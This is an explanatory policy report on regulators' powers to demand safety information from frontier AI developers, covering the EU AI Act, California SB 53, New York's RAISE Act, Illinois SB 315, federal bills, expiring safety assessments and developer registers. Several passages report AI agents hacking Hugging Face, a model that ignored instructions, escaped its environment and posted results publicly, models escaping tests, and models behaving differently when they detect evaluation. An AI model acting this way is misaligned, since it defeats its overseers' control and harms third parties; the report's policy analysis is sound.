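# Mandatory safety disclosure powers for regulators of frontier AI developers

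## Why regulators lack safety information, and the laws that now require it

Mandatory safety disclosure powers let a public authority require a company to hand over information about the hazards of its work. Regulators of nuclear plants, airlines and banks have held such powers for decades. The European Union enacted a version for artificial intelligence in its 2024 AI Act, and three US states have followed: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. All four laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, defined mainly by the computing power used to train them. Organizations that train these models are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

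Legislators worry about severe harms such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links a series of bills in Congress to that incident.

### What the developer knows

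Before releasing a model, a developer's staff test whether it can, for example, break into a computer network unaided or help a novice make a pathogen. Ordinary subscribers have almost none of the information and access that staff use for these tests. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes what an evaluation team may need. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the list: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its written reasoning, a version with minimal guardrails, details of the training data, earlier test results, and preferably at least twenty business days to evaluate the model before release.

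Outsiders know even less about internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, whether or not the model has been released publicly. A model can write code and run experiments for its developer while nobody outside the company knows it exists. If it tampers with the controls on it during that time, a review at release would be too late to prevent it.

The public record also underrepresents near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did not. The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI, but when a model breaks out of a test environment and goes no further, nobody outside the company sees it. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI 2026). Their letter names no company or incident to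 support this claim, and nobody outside the companies is well placed to confirm or refute it, which is the problem disclosure laws address.

Giving regulators raw documents would not be enough, because the companies also employ many of the people who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), takes as a starting point for policy that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The pool of experts seems small. By the time the study was published, one of its thirteen writers had gone to the California office that receives SB 53 reports, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

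Legal powers also cannot make developers disclose explanations they do not have. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

### Why a developer might hold it back

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to withhold safety information. A detailed test report can show rivals how capable the next model is, and a bad result can delay a launch that investors are counting on. Developers also face lawsuits, in which the other side's lawyers want the company's own notes on an incident. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

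In October, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued for federal oversight of AI on competitive grounds. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him on "too much profit motive" and a "collective action problem," in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind those that don't unless they share common safeguards. If that is right, a disclosure duty that binds every developer puts each at less of a disadvantage than disclosing alone would, but only relative to rivals the law covers.

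Developers do not always resist, though. Wiblin notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators with broad access inside every frontier company. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure and third-party auditing as ideas that large developers and safety advocates both support. So far, however, agreement on disclosure in general has been easier to get than agreement on having someone check the disclosures. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), New York's legislators took compulsory third-party evaluation out of the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before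 the final text.

### Four kinds of power

Much of the relevant safety information is in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for measuring severe risks and responding when they reach set levels. A safety assessment is a written finding, as of a given date, on what severe risks a named model poses and whether its safeguards are adequate. A company can therefore publish an excellent framework without telling a regulator anything about the model it is training now.

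Outside assessors and safety boards, as well as the regulator, may examine such documents. An outside assessor is a private body, separate from the developer and the government, that examines a developer's models or safety practices. A safety board is a public body that investigates hazards and recommends changes but usually cannot order them. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for air crashes.

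The legal powers themselves come in four kinds:

- A standing duty to report obliges the developer to send information on a schedule, without anyone asking. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- An information request is an order to supply named documents or answers by a deadline. The European Commission can make such requests of frontier developers under the AI Act.
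- A right to inspect lets officials examine the model or the developer's operations for themselves. The Commission can request access to a model in order to evaluate it.
- A duty to report incidents starts a clock when something goes wrong. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours.

Regulators tend to want several of these powers because each fails in a different way. A standing duty covers only what its drafters thought to list, and California's internal-use duty requires a summary of the assessment, on a schedule the developer may propose. An information request can obtain more detail, but someone at the regulator must first suspect there is something to ask for. Inspection can reveal what the developer never wrote down, if the inspectors know where to look.

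What developers must report depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. According to Kodama and Chen's summary of SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The same is true of unauthorized access to model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls counts even if nobody is injured. But many near misses involve a model escaping control in some other way without hurting anyone, and these may never appear in a report.

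Kodama and Chen describe standing duties and incident duties in California. The European Commission has those and the two more intrusive powers. However, the European rules are less clear than California's on internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

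### From promises to statutes

According to CSIS, 20 leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. That September, California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Its much lighter successor, SB 53, became law a year later, and New York and Illinois then passed similarly light laws. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed.

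The state laws require companies to continue much of what they were already doing. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer writes its own safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure laws are supposed to ease this problem by producing the evidence needed for firmer rules later. This defense is reasonable, but it depends on the disclosures being accurate and on legislators having time to act on them.

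The table gives the position in the first days of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Enforcer | Status | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (frontier model rules) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Law | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Law | January 1, 2026 |
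| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | Law | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | Law | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New under secretary of commerce | Bill in House committee; not law | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposal; not law | None |
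| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Senate bill announced December 3, 2026; not law | None |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft; not law | None; most measures would wait 18 months |

Only the laws in the first two rows bind developers today. SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). In Europe, developers had a year to comply before the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026, a change the Commission describes as modest. Its AI Office was already holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before then. It still prefers to start with these, and reserves formal requests, fines and orders to withdraw a model for cases where dialogue is not enough.

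Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a duty with no analog in California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audits start later than the rest of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the duty to have a safety framework. Until then, none of the three state laws in the table requires a developer to let an outside assessor check its work.

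### The federal bills and the accord

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump that AP describes as voluntary. The administration has since added deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31 and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. A company that misses a deadline would break its promise to the White House but would not violate a statute.

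The bills would change that, and they differ in who would check developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. It was referred to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations, which are outside assessors licensed by the government. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the changes would widen incident reporting, displace only weaker state laws, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.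 Those disclosure and audit duties would directly address internal use.

Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, and that it also relies on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three bills, but say its biggest problem is the long delay before most of it takes effect. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published only an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,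 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

None of this is close to passing. AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas would make it into a final bill, and Trump has objected to anything that could hinder an industry he regards as vital to global competition. Democrats take over both chambers in January with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a bill Trump opposed would need a substantial number of Republican votes.

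California may well act first. Its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has published recommendations that would give state-licensed evaluators full access to a developer's people and information, let the state see the evaluators' unredacted findings, and require a report of any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The legislature returns on December 7. Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes that a California law passed in the ordinary way next year would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect on signature but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only simple majorities but would take effect about three months after the session ends.

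## Safety assessments that carry a date and expire

The laws and bills described above call for developers to assess their models for severe risks, but they are much vaguer about how long an assessment remains valid. A time-limited assessment would cover one version of a model, in stated uses, until an expiry date or until some event made the assessment unreliable. The developer would then have to renew it or stop those uses. A vehicle inspection certificate works in roughly the same way. It covers one car and expires on a stated day, after which the owner may not drive the car.

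No AI law in force contains the whole arrangement, though parts of it appear in the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 and bills before Congress. Operators of oil platforms, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have worked under similar arrangements for decades.

### The parts of a time-limited assessment

A complete assessment would have eight parts:

- The exact version of the model. Developers often update a model without changing its product name, so the assessment has to identify a particular set of weights, along with the filters and monitoring around it.
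- The date of signature, and the date on which the assessors stopped collecting evidence. Drug companies call the cutoff for evidence the data lock point.
- The use covered. A model that is safe in a sealed test environment may not be safe when employees run it on the company's own code.
- The evidence, including tests that went badly and anything the assessors could not examine.
- A named signatory, senior enough to delay a launch.
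- The expiry date.
- The events that end the assessment early, such as further training or a serious incident.
- What the developer may not do once the assessment lapses. This could range from releasing new versions to running the model at all.

Developers often organize the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. They start with a claim, such as that employees can safely use the model to write code, then break it into smaller claims and support each with test results or other evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available for AI into four kinds: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent it from causing one, it is capable of harm but reliably avoids it, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

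How soon a safety case goes out of date depends partly on the kind of argument it makes. A finding that a model is too weak to help build a pathogen may no longer hold after one more training run. A case that relies on controls fails when someone finds a way around them or the developer loosens them.

Some of the eight parts already exist in company practice or in proposals. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, when the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Those conditions are effectively early triggers. On signatures, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed that AI executives certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal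 Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

AI rules most often leave out the consequence of a lapse. Without one, an expiry date is only a reminder.

### Why assessments of AI models go stale

An oil platform changes slowly between inspections. A frontier model can change within weeks, and so can the ways people use it.

The most obvious reason a safety assessment goes out of date is that the developer trains the model further. Developers routinely do this with finished models, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The new version may have gained abilities or learned to cheat in situations where the old one did not, so earlier test results may not hold for it.

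A model can also become more dangerous without any new training. It may complete tasks it failed during testing if it is given a web browser, more time to work or better software for organizing its steps. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by treating any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

OpenAI met a related problem in 2026 with a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited internal use exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The tests were therefore incomplete even before anyone changed the model. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. In one incident, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its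 way onto the internet and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

Developers' internal use of their own models is growing fast enough that this alone can make a safety assessment out of date. Transformer reports that over six months OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. A developer might reasonably find a model acceptable as a coding aid for one team, but that finding would not cover the same model once it was writing most of the code used to build its successor.

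Finally, testing methods improve, and better ones can reveal a dangerous capability in a model that hasn't changed for months. Old tests also lose value as models improve, because a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. The resulting error can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, so old tests keep some value for comparing models.

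An expiry date is more useful for catching gradual changes that nobody flags, such as a slow spread of internal use or a series of small improvements in testing, than for catching sudden ones. Sudden changes, such as a training run or a new tool, need to trigger a new assessment before the old one expires.

### How older industries set the clock

The modern offshore safety case came out of the Piper Alpha disaster. On July 6, 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas condensate leaked and ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people.

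Lord Cullen's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) made 106 recommendations. The central one was that each operator should work out what could cause a major accident on its own installation and show, in a safety case, that it had the risks under control. Cullen intended the safety case primarily to convince the company itself and secondarily to convince the regulator.

British regulations require the operator of a production platform to write a safety case that identifies and evaluates the major hazards and describes its controls and its system for managing safety. The operator must send the case to the regulator months before it plans to start, and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. Before making a material change, it must revise the case and have it accepted again. It must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator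 a summary.

The first regulations, from 1992, required operators to resubmit the case every three years. The 2005 regulations replaced this with the five-yearly review, partly to reduce paperwork. An operator that misses the review date breaks the law, and inspectors can order it to stop dangerous work, but acceptance does not lapse automatically. Operators must have the regulator's acceptance before they begin operating and before they make each material change.

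Europe's rules for chemical sites work similarly. The current Seveso directive, from 2012, is named after an Italian town near which a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It requires operators of the most hazardous sites to write a safety report before construction or operation. They must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge, including lessons from near misses, justify it. They must also review it, and update it if necessary, before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. Authorities must prohibit the use of a site whose preventive measures are seriously deficient. They may also prohibit use if a report is overdue, but this is not automatic.

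Nuclear operators carry out a periodic safety review about every ten years, and EU law has made ten years the maximum interval since 2014. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) lists 14 factors to examine, among them aging equipment, hazard analysis, human factors and experience at other plants. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as those it was built to meet. In 2021, for example, France's regulator used a ten-year review to require upgrades that would bring the country's 32 oldest operating reactors closer to its newest design. Some countries tie renewal of the operating license to the review, while others license plants indefinitely and use the review to set new conditions.

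Ten years between safety assessments would be far too long for a frontier model, and it can be too long for a reactor if the operator withholds what it learns in between. In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defenses were designed for a wave of about 6 meters. The company did not raise the defenses, and it gave the regulator the estimate only on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami that caused the meltdowns. If a rule had ended the plant's hazard assessment on any such finding, and the company had obeyed it, the company and the regulator would have begun arguing over the defenses three years earlier.

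Drug regulation offers the most useful timetable for AI. Under the standard EU schedule, a company sends regulators a periodic safety update report every six months during a medicine's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. The early reports are frequent because little is known about a new medicine. Regulators can also demand a report sooner. In each report, the company weighs everything known about the medicine's risks against its benefits, and regulators may respond by changing, suspending or revoking its authorization. A late report does not cancel the authorization automatically. Developers replace frontier models so quickly that, on this schedule, most would need a report every six months until they were retired.

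Automatic expiry would therefore be stricter than what most of these industries have. Their regulators mainly require permission before operation and before major changes, with periodic reviews as a backup. The case for going further with AI depends on how quickly models change, since a model can go through several versions before an official decides what to do about an overdue report.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

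The most serious objection is that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise that reassures people about a hazard nobody has properly examined. The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in midair. It then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

The Nimrod fleet's safety case was finished only the year before one of its aircraft was lost. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. Design changes over several decades, including the addition of midair refueling, had created the danger. The safety case was meant to find this kind of hazard, and Haddon-Cave judged that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

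BAE Systems, which wrote the case, left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make the scale of this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's team dealt with the remaining hazards on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. These failures rested on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became, in Haddon-Cave's words, "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise."

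An expiry date would not have helped, because the case was nearly new. Short expiry dates could even make the problem worse. A team that has to renew a long document every six months will be tempted to copy the old one and change the date, and developers now have models that could draft the renewal in minutes.

AI developers also have less settled science to draw on than aircraft engineers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that a safety case for an AI model would be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

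Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases," so that their writers would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He wanted them to be succinct, written in-house, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documentation. He also wanted identifiable individuals to be responsible for airworthiness, with a strong independent regulator overseeing them. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

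"Home-grown" meant that the people who operate and understand the aircraft should do most of the work, with less reliance on consultants. This is in tension with proposals to give AI assessments to outside firms. One way to reconcile them is to have the developer's engineers write a short safety case and outsiders look for flaws in it.

The Nimrod example is a strong argument against judging a safety case by its length or by whether every section is present. It is a weaker argument against requiring one, because without a safety case nobody would have had a list of open hazards to ask about. For AI, a sensible renewal would probably be a few pages on what has changed, which earlier conclusions no longer hold and which hazards remain open.

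### What the AI rules require

The central document under the Code of Practice is the model report, which describes the model, explains why the developer considers its risks acceptable and gives the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the relevant part of the Code, treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's lifecycle and commits signatories to keep checking that their safeguards work.

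Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, changes in use, serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods. A developer that deliberately changes a model it sells must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market.

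The Code also sets a six-month schedule for a developer's most capable models. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update these reports. It says it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. Models in that last category can also go on sale without an external evaluation, according to Kodama and Chen.

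Each exception is reasonable, but together they leave the developer to judge whether the six-month date has any effect. A model can also stay on the market after its report goes out of date. To change that, the European Commission would have to notice the lapse, ask for information and, if that failed, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use come twice as often as the Code's updates, but the law requires less in them. It requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither the law nor the Code specifies what information about internal use developers must include. A developer that fails to send the summary faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it may keep using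 the model.

Charnock and colleagues propose making such summaries more useful by having developers explain which tasks their internal models do, how long the models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers would also say whether they had tried to get a model to fool its monitors. They would report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Some of the suggested benchmarks may be approaching saturation, where the best models score near the top and further gains hardly show, so the answers about use and oversight would probably stay useful for longer than the scores.

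Among the American bills, the July text of the FRONTIER Act is unusually detailed on timing. It copies California's quarterly summaries but improves on them by requiring the new under secretary of commerce to agree to any different schedule a developer proposes. Representative Trahan's November revision was still only a section-by-section summary on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

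The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). A developer would fall in this group if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and its lead assessor would sign a statement that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. If the IVO determined between regular reports that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

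These early triggers are strong, but the regular report covers the developer more than any particular model. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes it as an ongoing assessment of whether the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations are adequate. A two-month-old report could therefore predate the model that employees now use most.

An overdue safety report would not by itself stop one of the largest developers from operating a frontier model. The six-month deadline binds the IVO, which could lose its license for missing it, and the bill does not list missing that deadline among developer violations. The bill is stricter about registration. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement of details such as its address and owners.

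Other bills would hold up a model before its release. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, comes closest to the offshore rule on material changes. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would submit a covered model to the National Security Agency before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, so an agency too understaffed to finish on time would approve models by default.

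OpenAI's internal process has stricter checkpoints than any law in force. In September, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, it had introduced a safety case process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI says it has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

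These stops are tied to stages of development, not calendar dates, and OpenAI enforces them itself. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the framework does not mention safety cases. Until OpenAI adds them, skipping a safety case would not by itself break the framework.

### One model, assessed in January and retrained in March

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by every rule above completes an assessment of a model on January 1, intended to last six months. It sells the model in Europe and the United States, and its own employees use it too. In March it retrains the model to handle longer tasks and gives the new version to employees, then releases it to customers in April. Assume the July FRONTIER Act has become law and is fully in force.

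With all eight parts in place, the January assessment would not cover the retrained version. Employees could go on using the January version until July 1, but nobody could use the new one until it had its own assessment. The actual and proposed rules work out differently:

| Regime | Employees get the new version in March | Customers get it in April | July 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed deadline for a new report; use continues | New assessment and updated report must come first | Next six-monthly update falls in about October, unless an exception applies |
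| SB 53 | Next quarterly summary covers it, if the developer has assessed its internal use | Developer publishes a report by the release date, if the change is substantial | No effect |
| July FRONTIER Act | IVO files a supplemental report if it decides its January finding no longer holds; use continues | Developer publishes a report by the release date, if the version is new or substantially modified | Next IVO report is due; a late one does not stop use |
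| OpenAI's process | Safety review must come first | Another safety review must come first | No effect |

Of the three public regimes, only the EU Code requires the developer to finish a new assessment before proceeding, and only for the April release. If the developer limited the retrained version to its employees and kept selling the January version, even the six-month date could pass without a new report, because the model on the market would not have changed.

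Under the FRONTIER Act, the response would depend largely on whether the IVO learned about the retraining. The bill gives the IVO access to the developer's records and systems on request, but the verification section does not explicitly require the developer to announce a training run. If the IVO determined on March 20 that its January finding no longer held, its supplemental report would be due by March 27. The developer would then have until about April 17 to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. Employees would have the retrained model throughout, and customers might have it too, unless the government issued an emergency order.

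The April release could also fall outside the bill's definition of a substantial modification. The definition refers to "a significant change in how such model is deployed," such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, but retraining changes the model itself. The under secretary would have to write criteria for whether a retrained version counts as modified or new.

Under a simpler rule, offshore and chemical operators must update their safety assessments before making a major change. This rule would be easier to apply to AI than to an offshore platform, because a rebuilt deck is hard to undo, while a developer that has kept the January weights can return employees to the January version while assessors examine the new one.

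The July 1 deadline is harder to enforce. If the developer has not renewed any assessment, it has no assessed version to fall back on, and by then hospitals or software companies may depend on the model. A regulator would be reluctant to cut them off over a late document, and developers would know it. A more believable rule would let existing customers keep using the model for a short fixed period after the lapse, but immediately bar new releases, further training and any expansion of internal use.

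## Registering developers and demanding documents

A regulator can question a developer only if it knows that the developer exists and that the law covers it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this can become circular when a company uses a model only internally. Whether the law covers such a model may depend on how much computing power the developer used to train it and what employees do with it. The developer has those facts, and the regulator may have no authority to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

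Kwon and Casper give the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, as one example. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but officials cannot send a request to a company they have not identified. The bill would ban developers that didn't comply from releasing their models. As they read it, a company that never released anything could ignore the requirement for years unless an employee reported it.

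Regulators are more likely to be unaware of a frontier model than of the company developing it. Training a frontier model from scratch takes thousands of specialized chips, which a company would struggle to buy and power unnoticed. But a developer that already has the chips can start another training run, or give its employees a new model, and leave little evidence.

### Notices and registers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of each model that reaches a computing threshold. They must do so within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so they often know before training ends. The Commission publishes a list of these models, and can add a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable or far-reaching as those above it.

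The reporting duty is weakest for models used only internally, because the Act's definition leaves out research models that are not yet on the market. A developer could argue that it need not report a model it has no plans to sell. Kwon and Casper think the Act would still cover most internal models in everyday use. They cite a recital that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. They acknowledge that key boundaries are untested.

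From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement gives the company's names, its New York offices, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the law's revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

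Illinois has copied this system, with annual renewal. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. California's SB 53 has no register, as Latham & Watkins notes, so officials there have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

| Law or bill | Computing threshold for a model (operations) | Size test for the main company duties | What the developer files | Renewal |
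| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notice of each model | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | No registration | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Statement about the company | Every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Statement about the company | Every year |
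| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Statement about the company | Every year |

The American registers would mostly give officials information that is already public. They list companies, and Kwon and Casper object that such a list does not show which systems a developer runs internally or how capable those systems are. The quarterly summaries of internal risk help somewhat, but they need not list every model.

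New York could do better without a new law. Its statute requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office," meaning the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the RAISE Act. The office also has rulemaking authority, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could try to require each developer to list every model above the threshold, including those in internal use, with the date training ended. A developer might object that the statute covers only information about the company. But another section of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, which would strengthen the state's position.

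The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same broad wording about what the statement must contain. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the under secretary of commerce prescribe only the form and manner of the statement. It also gives no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so registration would not work as a license.

The federal bill could also end the state registers. Rep. Trahan's office told Saxena that the original bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of all three states. Her November revision would displace only weaker state laws, so a state that demanded a list of models would have a better chance of keeping its register.

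### Where to draw the line

All of these laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it beforehand and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. It is measured in arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take nearly five months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about two weeks to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵. If an hour on one chip costs $2, reaching the American threshold would cost roughly $140 million and reaching the European one $14 million.

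The American laws then add a test of company size. A developer with a model over the threshold but revenue below the cutoff must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information when it releases the model. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, register or send summaries about internal use.

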